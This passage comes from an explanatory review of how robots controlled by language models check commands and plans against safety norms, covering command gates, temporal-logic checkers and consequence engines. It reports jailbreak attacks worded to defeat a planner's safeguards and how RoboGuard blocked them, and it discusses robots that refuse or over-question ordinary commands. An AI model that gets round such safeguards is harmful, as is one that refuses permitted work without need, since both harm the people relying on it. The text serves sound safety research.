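| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 79.5% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot ask | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot ask | Cannot ask |

SafeGate was the only system to accept none of the 100 unsafe commands and nearly all of the safe ones. With only 100 unsafe commands tested, its true acceptance rate on similar commands could still be as high as about 3%. SafeGate's lead over SELP on safe commands may be due to chance (p = 0.109). SELP was at a disadvantage on unsafe commands because its designers had assumed it would receive only safe ones.

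SafeGate did much worse on the 46 ambiguous commands, for which the right response was to ask. It asked about 13 and decided the other 33 without asking, while GPT-4o alone asked about 42. Obi and colleagues argue that SafeGate asks selectively and can resolve some of these commands through its analysis, but they also write that its deferrals need more work. For a care robot, the low rate of asking is the most worrying result in the table, because commands like the medicine request need a question. The headline figure of 0% leaves such commands out.

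A further test used 30 simulated household scenes in which the hazard came from a combination of harmless things, from missing information, or from the state of the home after the task. SafeGate blocked all 30 commands, while RoboGuard authorised 28. SELP authorised all ten commands with missing information, such as an order to bring "the bottle" to "the person". Every scene was hazardous, so the test could not measure how often a system blocks safe commands. The paper gives no success rates for the trials on a physical robot and reports only that the gate detected unsafe commands and that the monitoring was useful.

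### Harmless sentences and missing hazards

The words of a command often do not show whether it is dangerous. "Release it" is harmless when the robot is holding a sponge. In Scheutz and colleagues' demonstration, the robot obeys an order to raise its arms, which breaks no norm. The next order is dangerous only because of the combination of raised arms, a knife and a person in front of the robot. The robot refuses it because someone has written a rule for that combination.

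A command may also leave open how the robot should carry it out. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues imagine a contractor who asks a robot for one more plank for the floor. The robot agrees, leaves the house and rips a board off the neighbour's fence. The request itself was fine, so a check on the instruction would have passed it, and only a check on the plan could have caught the theft.

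SafeGate's language model can take context into account without a rule for every combination, but the result then depends on what the model identifies. The fixed rules always give the same decision for the same list of hazards, but if the model leaves a hazard off the list, no rule applies to it and the command goes through by default. Whenever SafeGate authorised an ambiguous command, its analysis must have marked no missing fact as critical. The 12 cells are not independent checks, because the same model fills them all.

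A robot may also lack time for a thorough check, because people usually want it to act at once. Scheutz and colleagues suggest that it should then either refuse if there is any chance of a violation or admit that it has not considered everything. Refusing would be a poor default for the care robot, because its patient would go without help whenever the robot was short of time.

### The cost of asking

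At the rates in Obi and colleagues' test, a robot given 30 safe commands a day would question about 14 of them if it used GPT-4o alone, and one or two if it used SafeGate. Few people would put up with 14 needless questions a day, and those who did might start answering without thinking.

Slavkovik and colleagues therefore want robots to examine a command only when there is reason to. The robot could have a fixed list of triggers, such as anything involving private information. It could start checking when a threshold is crossed, such as when a command interrupts an ongoing task. Or it could check commands at random at first and learn which kinds need it. All of these methods reduce the number of checks, but the robot may miss commands it should have examined. For example, a robot that checked only commands about taking medicine would not check an order to put a closed bottle beside a baby.

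Asking for clarification can also do moral harm. Briggs and colleagues cite evidence that a robot that asks about an improper command can be a bad moral influence on the person who gave it and on any bystanders. A robot that asks which of two people it should hit implies that it is willing to hit one of them. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) proposes that a robot simulate a few possible meanings of an ambiguous command and check that they are permissible before it mentions them. The robot cannot check every meaning, because an order like "Take the thing to the place" may have thousands of reasonable interpretations.

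Refusing too readily is also a failure. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, gives the robot rules to follow while carrying out requests. A robot that breaks a rule fails the test, and so does one that refuses or does nothing, because it could have reached the goal within the rules.

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested how a robot performs if it can only obey or refuse. In their simulator, a robot learns by trial and error when to obey, refuse, ask a question or propose an alternative. Without the last two options, the share of risky commands that ended in harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, and a combined score for refusing when it should, and only then, fell from 0.81 to 0.46. Because they removed both options together, the result does not show how much asking questions contributed on its own. The simulator also assumes that every question halves the error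 in the robot's estimate of the risk, but a real person's answer may be confused or dishonest.

### Whether people accept a robot that refuses

In the experiments so far, people have trusted robots that refuse dangerous orders more than robots that obey them. Kuzmenko and Shvai described ten clearly risky requests to 54 people, most of them aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine. In one, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate heavier than the robot is rated to carry. Participants rated their trust at an average of 2.84 out of 7 when the robot obeyed, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern about people getting hurt, and 6.20 when it refused and offered a safer alternative, such as fetching a dolly.

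In *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025) analysed answers from 55 people recruited from two US naval research centres. The participants read about two warehouse robots that were each ordered to put down a pallet in front of an emergency exit. One obeyed, and the other refused and cited safety regulations. On a scale from 0 to 5, participants rated the robot that refused 3.75 for trustworthiness and the obedient one 2.84. But they rated the robot that refused as slightly less predictable, and they were just as keen to have a good way of monitoring its decisions as the obedient robot's.

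Participants in both studies read about robots rather than meeting them, and every refusal was correct. Briggs and Wasylyshyn warn that mistaken refusals might make people trust a robot less than one that always obeys. Until someone tests this, the results support only robots that refuse correctly, and no current gate can guarantee correct refusals.

People also change their behaviour when a robot objects. In experiments that Briggs and colleagues review, participants had to tell a robot to knock over towers of soda cans, including a red one they had just seen it finish building. The robot, which a hidden person controlled, protested about the red tower and eventually acted distressed, but gave in after three repeated requests. Between a third and a half of the participants ended the task before it gave in. This is encouraging if the robot is right, but it also means that a robot could talk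 people out of something harmless, such as knocking over cans.

The wording of a refusal also affects how people judge the robot. Briggs and colleagues report an online experiment in which 58 people watched videos of a robot that had been teaching two people a board game. When one player left the room, the other asked the robot either for a hint or to look for money in the absent player's wallet. The robot responded with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me...?") or with a rebuke. It became clearly less likeable only when it rebuked the player who wanted a hint. There was weaker evidence that people found the mild question too soft a response to the wallet request. A robot that is unsure how serious a request is should therefore start with a mild response.

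*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 people in all. Robots regained more trust when they named the norm they had upheld than when they only explained why they had acted, even among people who thought the action was wrong. The care robot should therefore say that it needs the supervisor's permission because the wrong dose could hurt the patient. If it mentions only the broken connection, it explains its behavior without naming the norm.

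### When the person insists

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that people should be able to override some of a robot's refusals. A person may insist on an order that puts only themselves at risk, but the refusal stands if others are at risk, because they have not agreed to the danger. A person may also overrule the robot's objection that something is illegal or unethical, provided they understand which norm the robot will break and they accept liability. On this view, the patient could take responsibility and demand the painkiller.

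The exception for illegal and unethical orders is hard to reconcile with protecting others. One of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples is a robot that refuses to send phishing emails. The recipients of those emails have not agreed to receive them, and somebody else's acceptance of liability does not help them. A safer rule would let a person override a refusal, whatever its grounds, only when nobody else would bear the harm.

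## Checking the plan against norms

Once a robot accepts a request, its planner works out the steps. The plan contains information that the request did not, including the route, the states the robot will pass through, and the side effects of each step. For example, the plan may show whether the robot will carry a requested cup of tea past a child.

A check has to cover every step of the plan, because a plan can pass through an unsafe state and still end in a safe one. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that puts an apple on a stained plate and then wipes away the stains. A check of the final state alone would pass this plan. The benchmark, which has 161 simulated household tasks, therefore tests each safety condition just before or after the risky step. With only a general reminder about safety, the 2024 model GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks but only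 33.8% safely. It met 61.5% of the safety conditions that came into play, and 91.2% when the researchers gave it the exact conditions. Explicit norms can therefore help a planner a great deal if someone has written the right ones.

### One rule and a four-step plan

To check a plan automatically, a designer needs rules that can refer to time. Temporal logic adds terms such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), it has become the dominant language for writing rules against which to verify agents built on language models. The rule "never carry hot liquid while near a child" becomes

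G ¬(hot ∧ near)

Here G means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The term *hot* is true while the robot is carrying hot liquid, and *near* is true while it is near a child. A plan satisfies the formula if the two are never true at the same time.

Suppose a child is playing in the living room, which lies between the kitchen and the patient's bedroom. The table shows the state after each step of a plan to bring the patient tea.

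| Step | Action | *hot* | *near* | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up a cup of tea in the kitchen | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | Go to the living room | True | True | No |
| 3 | Go to the bedroom | True | False | Yes |
| 4 | Put the cup on the bedside table | False | False | Yes |

The plan fails at step 2, although every action in it is allowed. The robot may carry tea, and it may enter the living room. Software that compared each action with a list of forbidden ones would accept the plan.

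The tea plan would also pass some moral tests of whole plans. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) formalises three, which respectively require that a plan contain no inherently bad action, end in one of the best reachable states, and cause no bad outcome. If the child stays clear of the cup, the tea plan passes all three, but the temporal formula still rejects it because of the risk while it is carried out.

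The formula also has no term for a lid, so it would block a sealed flask just as it would an open cup.

Other rules require something to happen. "If the stove is on, it must eventually be off" is G(on → F off), where F means "eventually", and a plan that ends with the stove on breaks it. Rules with an "if" can hold for the wrong reason, which *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) calls vacuous satisfaction. For example, a robot that never registers the patient's pain satisfies "if the patient is in pain, relieve it" without doing anything.

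The permission rule in the medicine case needs the term "until", because the robot must not hand over the painkiller until the supervisor agrees. In standard temporal logic, "A until B" requires B to happen at some point, so no plan can satisfy the rule while the connection is down. A weaker version of "until" drops that requirement, but then a plan to wait all night satisfies the rule. If the designer adds a rule that the pain must eventually stop, and only the medicine can stop it, the planner again finds no plan. The logic can show that the rules conflict, but a different part of the robot has to decide which one to override.

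### Constraining the planner or checking its plan

A designer can give the rules to the planner, so that it searches only for plans that comply. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes one such planner, LIMP, which builds the robot's behaviour from a temporal-logic specification. Given the tea rule, such a planner would never produce a plan in which the robot enters the living room holding a hot cup. If there were another route to the bedroom through the hall, the planner could find it without a failed attempt.

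Alternatively, a separate program can check the plan after the planner finishes it, as SafeGate does with its task contracts. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) was an early paper to apply temporal-logic constraints to robots that plan with language models. A separate check works with any planner whose output it can read, and it can catch violations when a language model doesn't follow a rule in its prompt. The planner may need several attempts, though, and a specific reason such as "Step 2 brings hot tea near a child" helps it correct the plan more than a bare rejection does.

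*SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such feedback helps. Claude Opus 4.7 controlled a simulated household robot and could revise its behaviour up to three times. The share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points when a temporal-logic checker pointed out violations, and by 5.2 points when the same language model acted as the judge instead. In nearly 83% of the unsafe runs, the language model judge either called the run safe or blamed the wrong part. The comparison favours the logic checker somewhat, because temporal-logic rules also determined which runs counted as safe.

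A planner can also penalize violations and weigh the penalty against progress. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with a strict ban in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*. In their simulation, a robot arm pushed a cube across a nine-square grid, and a rule barred the cube from the centre square unless it had first received permission at a checkpoint.

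| How the planner treated the rule | Cube reached its goal | Runs that obeyed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Added a cost for each violation | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Discarded actions predicted to break it | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The strict planner reached the goal less often, largely because breaking the rule turned a sign red and the planner then had to stop. When violations only carried a penalty, the robot stayed useful but broke the rule in more than half the runs. That might be acceptable for a rule about muddy wheels on a carpet, but the designer should use a ban for hot tea near a child.

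Designers must also decide what happens when no rule covers a plan. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) let a plan run only if the agent can prove it is permissible. They recommend forbidding sensitive acts by default and permitting simple ones, such as walking. People can then add exceptions. For example, someone who has told the agent not to share their medical records may later let it tell their husband about their prescriptions.

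This system treats an obligation only as a permission. If the person says the agent must tell their children about an illness, the agent may tell them, but nothing prompts it to. Norms used in this way can stop a harmful plan but cannot make a robot start helping. Olson and colleagues built the system for a dialogue agent, so its performance on a robot is unknown.

### How RoboGuard turns general rules into constraints

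Nobody can write a rule in advance for every room and object a robot will encounter. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which derives specific constraints from a few general rules and a map.

1. Before the robot starts work, the designer writes the rules and describes the actions the robot can take. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.
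2. As the robot moves around, it builds a map of regions, the objects in them and the paths between them.
3. A language model reads the rules and the map, reasons step by step, and writes constraints in temporal logic. If the map contains a construction area, it might write G ¬goto(construction area). This model never receives the user's instructions, so a user cannot argue it out of a rule.
4. A conventional program converts the constraints into a state machine and feeds it the planner's actions one by one. If the machine ends in an accepting state, the plan goes ahead. Otherwise, the program discards the whole plan and keeps only the safety constraints.

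The researchers tested RoboGuard with a planner based on GPT-4o, in simulation and on a wheeled robot. The harmful tasks included blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person. Some requests were attacks worded to defeat GPT-4o's safeguards.

| Test | Unsafe plans executed without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans executed with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests, simulation | 1.3% | 0.2% |
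| Strongest attack prepared without access to RoboGuard, simulation | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Same attack, physical robot | 100% | 0% |

The planner rejected nearly all the plain requests by itself, so RoboGuard had little to prevent there. When attackers in the simulation could also see the map and RoboGuard's internal state, 5.2% of their attacks succeeded. The physical test used 35 harmful requests, so the true rate on similar requests could be as high as about 8%. RoboGuard blocked none of the safe tasks, but these were simple, such as inspecting a plant or finding a seat. Its results were much worse when Obi and colleagues compared it with SafeGate on different hazards and tasks, so a designer should measure its error rates again for each new setting.

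The state machine always enforces the constraints it receives, so RoboGuard fails when the language model writes the wrong ones. In some scenes, for instance, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the share of attacks that succeeded in simulated offices from 12.8% to 4.3%.

The designer can change RoboGuard's general rules without rebuilding anything. For a simulated disaster, Ravichandran and colleagues dropped the privacy rule, because the robot had to search for victims, and added one against obstructing first responders. With these rules, RoboGuard reduced the rate of unsafe plans executed from 97.5% to 2.5%.

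### Routes that the plan leaves open

The tea plan failed the check only because it listed the living room as a separate step. Many planners would just write "go to the bedroom" and leave the route to the navigation software. That plan would pass the check, but the robot would still carry the tea past the child.

*GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in RoboGuard. In one test, the only way to a laboratory was through a construction area. RoboGuard had correctly written a constraint against entering that area, but it accepted the plan because the plan named only the laboratory. When the researchers added the regions along the route to the plan, RoboGuard rejected it under the same constraint.

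Their system, GARV, needs a description of everything each action could do on the map. For "go to the bedroom", this includes every route the navigation software might choose. GARV then explores every combination of where the robot is, how far it has got in the plan, and whether it has broken a rule. If every possible route is safe, GARV certifies the plan. Otherwise it reports a route that breaks a rule. If the robot can make its navigation software follow a particular route, GARV also looks for the most efficient safe one.

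A plan can fail certification even if one of its routes is safe. In one test case, the route the software would normally select was safe, but an equally short one was not. GARV did not certify that plan, because the robot might take either route.

In 28 constructed cases, GARV exposed all 12 hidden hazards and gave the right verdict on the 16 other plans. A second test used 14 cases with plans from a language model and constraints from RoboGuard. RoboGuard alone passed two unsafe plans, blocked two and correctly passed five. The other five produced no verdict because the planner and the checker used different formats for the inspection command. A designer has to decide what the robot does after such an error, and for a risky task it should not continue as if the plan had passed.

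The researchers then put a hazard on the shortest route through randomly generated maps. GARV found a safe alternative in 72 of 90 tests, and in the other 18 no safe route existed within the permitted length. But a much simpler method, deleting the forbidden region from the map and searching again, gave the same result in all 90. A designer can use the simpler method for fixed no-go areas. GARV is more useful when the robot might take any of several routes, or when a rule depends on what happened earlier, such as entering an area only after passing a checkpoint.

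The check adds little delay. On maps with 100 regions, GARV's median time to verify a plan was at most 2 milliseconds, not counting the time to build the map. All the tests used fixed maps, and no physical robot carried out the plans.

### Missions with a branch for ethical constraints

A plan can also specify what the robot should do if it is about to break a norm. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for planning military robots' missions, developed largely at the US Naval Postgraduate School. A mission is a chart of goals, and each goal has three possible exits. The robot takes the first if it succeeds, the second if it fails beyond recovery, and the third if it recognises that continuing would violate an ethical constraint.

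The third exit is separate because an impending norm violation often calls for a different response than a failure does. A submarine with a broken engine may have to abandon its mission, while one that is about to break a rule of engagement may only need to consult its commander. A mission for the care robot might look like this.

| Goal | If it succeeds | If it fails for good | If a violation is imminent |
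|---|---|---|---|
| Get the supervisor's permission | Fetch the painkiller | Call the emergency doctor | A visitor could overhear: move away, then call |
| Fetch the painkiller | Hand over one dose | Tell the supervisor that the box is missing | A child is within reach: close the box and call an adult |
| Hand over one dose | Record the time and dose | Return the tablet to the box | The label does not match: keep the tablet and call the supervisor |

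Before the mission starts, software translates the chart into a formal description and tries to prove that the assigned robots have the capabilities the goals require, that no way of carrying out the mission breaks a constraint, and that at least one way might achieve the goals. People who don't know formal logic can still read the chart, which helps a commander take responsibility for it.

These proofs assume that the robot can recognise an imminent violation. The formal description only records whether a robot has that ability for each constraint, so the proof will still succeed if someone wrongly records that the care robot can always detect a child. The method also assumes that whoever writes the mission has settled any conflicts between priorities. In the medicine case, that person would have to decide beforehand what the robot should do when the supervisor is unreachable and the patient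 is in severe pain. They would have more time to think than the robot, but would know less about the patient's condition that night. If the situation fits none of the branches, the robot has to repair its plan during the task.

### From a written rule to a safe movement

Even when the check works correctly, the rule it enforces can be badly translated, or the robot can carry out a safe plan dangerously. Zhan and colleagues measured the errors language models made when translating safety rules into temporal logic, planning household tasks under such rules, and producing the detailed actions for a simulated robot.

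| Model | Rules translated correctly | Plans that were safe | Simulated runs that were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 89.9% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 91.9% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 84.5% | 96.5% | 34.9% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 did best of the three at the first two stages and worst at the last. The final column comes from a different simulator with different tasks, so the drop does not measure precisely how much safety the robots lost between planning and movement. But some dangers appear only in the details of carrying out a plan. A plan to put a phone on a counter may be safe, but the robot may choose a spot next to a puddle.

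Even these capable models translated 15% to 29% of the rules wrongly. Before a robot uses a formula, a person should therefore read it and test it on a few plans that are known to follow or break the rule.

Two engineers can also translate the same rule differently without either making an obvious mistake. "Keep the cube out of the centre square" could apply to the cube's midpoint or to the whole cube. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs of their strict planner both ways, and it obeyed the rule in 94.8% of runs on the first reading and 65.5% on the second. The tea rule has the same problem, since someone has to decide how many metres count as "near".

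### When the map is wrong or out of date

A guarantee from any of these checks holds only if the robot's map is accurate and the rules cover the danger. If a child is in the living room but missing from the map, the tea plan still passes. RoboGuard had no constraint against hitting a person until the robot had found someone and added them to its map.

Perception errors were the main reason Waldner and colleagues' strict planner broke the rule so often. The planner estimated the cube's position from camera images and predicted where each push would send it. When it used the true positions from the simulator instead, compliance rose from about 65% to 93%. The errors also caused false alarms. Of 129 orders to move the cube out of the forbidden square, 68 came when the cube was not there.

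Compliance rose to 88.7% when the planner added a safety margin by treating the cube as 4 centimetres larger on each side. The cube also reached its goal more often. The legal reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 12.5 seconds of planning for each action.

*LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses ranges in place of exact measurements. Its system certifies a movement only if the movement satisfies every written constraint for all the values that the robot's perception allows, such as any weight of a cup between 320 and 400 grams. In a test with a real arm, the system correctly predicted whether each of 30 recorded movements would succeed, while GPT-6 Astra was right about two. Its constraints concern physics and the task, but a designer could treat a child's position in the same way. If the child could be anywhere within two metres of where the robot last saw them,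 the tea rule would have to hold for all those positions. This reduces misses, though it still fails if the child has moved more than two metres. It also blocks more routes, and in a small flat it might block all of them.

The world can change after the check, too. While the robot is pouring the tea, the child may run from the living room into the hall that the approved plan uses. A robot can repeat the check before every step and whenever the map changes. Running the formula again takes milliseconds, but generating new constraints with a language model takes longer.

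Another approach is to prepare for changes in advance. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that classical planners look for a sequence of actions from one fixed starting state. Other software can build a controller that responds correctly to whatever happens in the environment. Such a controller could keep the robot in the kitchen whenever a child was in the hall. But it covers only the events its designers described, and a child who runs out from behind a door may reach the cup before the robot finishes its current step.

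## Predicting the consequences of each option

A check on a plan finds only the dangers that someone has described in a rule. A robot that predicts the results of its actions can also find harm that nobody listed, as long as it can tell that someone will end up hurt. It can also predict the result of doing nothing, so it can discover that it ought to step in.

### A collision that prevents a fall

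*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a scenario in which a person is walking towards a hole they haven't noticed. A nearby robot simulates each of its four possible moves and rates the danger to itself and to the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a slow collision.

| Robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
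| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide before the person reaches the hole |

A robot programmed to protect only itself would turn left or stand still. Under the paper's rule, the robot does this only if the person is equally safe whatever it does. Otherwise it chooses the move least dangerous to the person, so here it goes right and bumps into them. Software that the researchers call a consequence engine simulates and compares the moves. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can work without it.

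### Inside the ethical layer

Vanderelst and Winfield built on the consequence engine to design their ethical layer, which has four modules.

The generation module adds options to those the controller proposes. In a factory, for example, it could add the option of stopping a worker who is approaching a dangerous machine, whatever job the robot is doing.

The prediction module starts from the current positions of the robot and the people around it and predicts what would happen under each option. It uses models of the robot's controller, human behavior, and the physical surroundings.

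The evaluation module gives each predicted outcome either a score or a pass/fail result. It can then forbid an option or force the controller to carry one out. If every option is bad, it can send the generation module a request for new ones that avoid the particular harm it has found.

The interpretation module turns the result into an explanation for people. Vanderelst and Winfield did not build this module for their experiments.

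The generation module lets the ethical layer add options that the robot's controller did not generate, which a pure veto cannot do. If a robot is on its way to fetch a parcel, its controller generates only ways of fetching the parcel. A veto could reject all of them and the person would still fall into the hole, because saving the person requires the option of going to the hole.

The first consequence engine tested a grid of 30 points around the hole and the robot's destination. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue that this works only where the robot has few possible actions. Their planner starts only if every task the controller proposes would leave the person too close to danger. It then suggests three places to intercept the person: the earliest point on their path that the robot can reach in time, and two points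 further along.

This saves computing time, but the planner can propose only the kinds of rescue its designers thought of. If they programmed it only to block someone's path, for example, it will not propose switching on a light. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that their rule of thumb does not generalise well.

### Turning distance into a score

In Vanderelst and Winfield's experiments, the only harm was ending up close to a dangerous place. The layer scored each option with the formula

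q = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the predicted final distance, in metres, from the danger. The score q is close to 0 at the dangerous spot, 0.5 at 25 centimetres, and close to 1 further away.

Suppose a person is about to end up 0.1 metres from the danger, and the robot could stop them at 0.6 metres.

- If the robot carries on: q = 1 / (1 + exp(1.5)) ≈ 0.18
- If the robot intercepts them: q = 1 / (1 + exp(−3.5)) ≈ 0.97

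The gap of 0.79 exceeds the 0.2 threshold for an override, so the layer sends the robot to intercept. Stopping the person at 1 metre instead of 0.6 metres would add only 0.03 to the score.

The layer scores the robot's own distance from danger with the same formula. If the person has given no order and scores above 0.75, which means they will end up more than about 36 centimetres from the danger, the layer adds the two scores. Otherwise it counts only the person's score, so danger to the robot does not affect the total once someone has given an order. If the person is then safe whatever the robot does, all the options score the same and the layer does not override the order.

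In the 2016 design, an override required the best option to beat the worst by more than 0.2. In the 2017 version, Vanderelst and Winfield required the best option to beat the next best by at least 0.2, so that small errors in the scores would not make the robot keep switching. But suppose two ways of intercepting the person score 0.97 and 0.95, and carrying on scores 0.18. Taken literally, the 2017 rule would prevent the rescue, because the two good options score too closely. A designer could avoid both the switching and the missed rescue by comparing the best option with what the robot is already doing.

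### Four experiments with two Nao robots

Vanderelst and Winfield tested the layer on a Nao, a humanoid robot about 60 centimetres tall. A second Nao played the human. The robots walked in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena with two small tables, A and B, and the researchers designated one of them dangerous. Both robots stopped automatically when they came within half a metre of each other, so the first could protect the "human" by getting in its way.

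The robot inferred the "human's" destination from its gaze and assumed that it would walk there in a straight line. The robot then compared up to five options: going to A, to B, or to one of three points on the predicted path. The rules came from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own safety third. Vanderelst and Winfield chose these laws as a convenient test and do not recommend them for real robots.

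| Experiment | Situation | What the robot did | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | The robot is heading for B, which is dangerous; the "human" stands still | Went to A instead | 5 |
| Obedience | The same, but the "human" orders the robot to go to B | Went to B | 5 |
| Human safety | The "human" walks towards A, which is dangerous; the robot is heading for B | Stopped the "human", then went to B | 5 |
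| Safety against an order | The same, but the "human" has ordered the robot to go to B | Stopped the "human" first, then obeyed | 5 |

In the human safety experiment, the robot had to go closer to the danger than the "human" did. In a version of the last experiment in which A was safe, the robot went straight to B as ordered, so it put off obeying only when there was someone to protect.

Five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%. The conditions were also easy, because overhead cameras tracked both robots and the researchers specified which table was dangerous. The experiments therefore did not test whether a robot could recognise danger for itself. The "human" always stopped when something blocked its way, whereas a person might step around the robot or trip over it.

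### Predicting what people will do

A robot's model of a person limits how accurate its predictions about that person can be. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, describes further tests of the assumption that others will keep moving in a straight line. In one, a robot with a consequence engine travelled down a corridor among five robots that moved at random. It kept all of them outside its safety radius by taking a slightly longer route.

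The assumption that others will go straight on worked less well when two robots with consequence engines approached each other, each using it to predict the other's path. In four of the five runs they passed without trouble. In the other, they turned into each other's path at the same moment and kept blocking each other, as people sometimes do on a pavement. People also change course when they see a robot coming, so a robot that ignores this will sometimes get in their way.

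In some of the experiments, the robot also called out "danger!" to the "human". If the "human" replied "ok, understood", the robot reclassified it from irresponsible to responsible and did not intervene. This is a simple way to avoid blocking someone who has already seen the hole, but it would not help with a toddler or with someone who says yes without listening.

Vanderelst and Winfield think that a model of human behaviour needs to cover only what matters for the robot's job. Their example is RIBA, a nursing robot that estimates how comfortable a person is while it lifts them from a bed. The care robot could use a similar model to choose how to turn its patient over. Even so, *Artificial consciousness* (2023) describes the need to build such models as the weakness of the whole approach.

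### Simulation or learned associations

A robot can predict the result of an action by simulating it or by using associations, which are stored links between actions and outcomes that someone has programmed or that the robot has learned. Vanderelst and Winfield point out that both methods can be crude or detailed.

| | Low fidelity | High fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A table of what follows from delivering a parcel to each room | A neural network that predicts how an action will change the sensor readings |
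| Simulation | Everyone moves in a straight line at a constant speed | A physics simulator that models bodies and sensors |

Their experiments used low-fidelity simulation. Associations usually need less computing than simulation, but a simulation can correctly predict what will happen in a situation the robot has never encountered. If someone leaves a ladder in the corridor, the simulator can predict a collision with it even if nobody listed ladders as a hazard.

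However, a physics simulator cannot predict how a painkiller will affect a patient. Vanderelst and Winfield discuss a robot that reminds patients to take their medicine, and suggest that a health worker or a database could supply the expected benefits and harms. The care robot could look up how long severe pain usually lasts without treatment and how often one dose causes problems. It would also have to look up the effect of a second dose, in case the patient has already taken one.

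Learned world models combine features of both methods. They are neural networks that learn from recordings how a scene changes after an action, and can then predict several steps ahead. Engineers do not have to write down the physics of a cup or a blanket. Waldner and colleagues' cube-pushing robot used such predictions to plan, but it was slow and often misjudged where the cube was. Most vision-language-action models do not make such predictions.

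Even with a perfect forecast, the robot still needs a way to judge which outcomes are bad. A world model might correctly predict that a closed bottle of medicine will end up beside a baby. Unless the evaluation step rates this outcome as dangerous, the robot will put the bottle there.

### How much a robot can simulate in time

The time available limits how many options a robot can consider and how far ahead it can look. For simulations that run one after another,

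number of options × seconds simulated per option = simulator speed × time available

The first consequence engine had half a second for each round of predictions, and its simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time. It could therefore simulate 300 seconds, enough to test 30 options for 10 seconds each. A more detailed simulator that ran only 20 times faster than real time could test just one such option in the same half second, so it could not compare options. The researchers ran the simulator on a separate laptop because the robot's own computer was not powerful enough.

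The Nao version of the layer ran about once a second. That was fast enough in the experiments because the "human" moved at no more than 0.03 metres per second, or 3 centimetres between predictions. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second would cover almost half the length of the arena in that time.

The Nao with the layer could also walk more than twice as fast as the "human". Few care robots could overtake a person in a hurry. The 2017 version discards any interception point that the robot cannot reach before the person does. If the person were walking at normal speed, it would probably discard every point, and the robot would need another kind of option, such as shouting a warning.

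A designer can shorten the delay by simulating less. The first engine's simulator would take about 0.08 seconds to simulate 10 seconds of each of five options, during which a person walks about 12 centimetres. Delay is much less of a problem in the medicine case, because the robot has minutes to compare waiting with giving a dose.

### Two people in danger at once

Winfield and colleagues ran the first experiments in 2014 with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. A robot on its own avoided the hole every time. When a second e-puck stood in for a person heading for the hole, the first robot diverted the second in every run and then continued to its own destination.

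The researchers then added a second "human", with both heading for the hole from equal distances. The robot rescued at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs, including both in 9%. In the remaining 42% or so, it rescued neither, even when it could easily have reached one.

The robot failed because it dithered between two equally urgent rescues. The engine made new predictions every half second and had no memory of its last choice. A tiny change in position could make the other rescue look better, so the robot turned back and ran out of time. It often succeeded only because the "humans" did not start at exactly the same place or time. The engine then sometimes detected danger to one of them first, and the robot set off before the engine detected danger to the other.

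Predicting afresh each time also corrected errors in earlier predictions, which arose because the e-pucks did not move in perfectly straight lines. A designer could keep this benefit by still updating the positions, and add a bonus for the rescue already under way. The bonus must be small enough that the robot still responds to a real change, such as the first person stopping on their own.

Vanderelst and Winfield found another fault when they repeated the test with Nao robots and made one "human" walk faster than the other. The robot went to save the slower one, who was further from the danger. The layer's designers had not foreseen this. Most people would first help whoever was about to get hurt and then try to reach the other, but the layer chose the single action with the best predicted score and could not plan one rescue after another.

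Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between two people in equal danger, but they decided not to because they thought the choice should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds.

### What a formal proof covers

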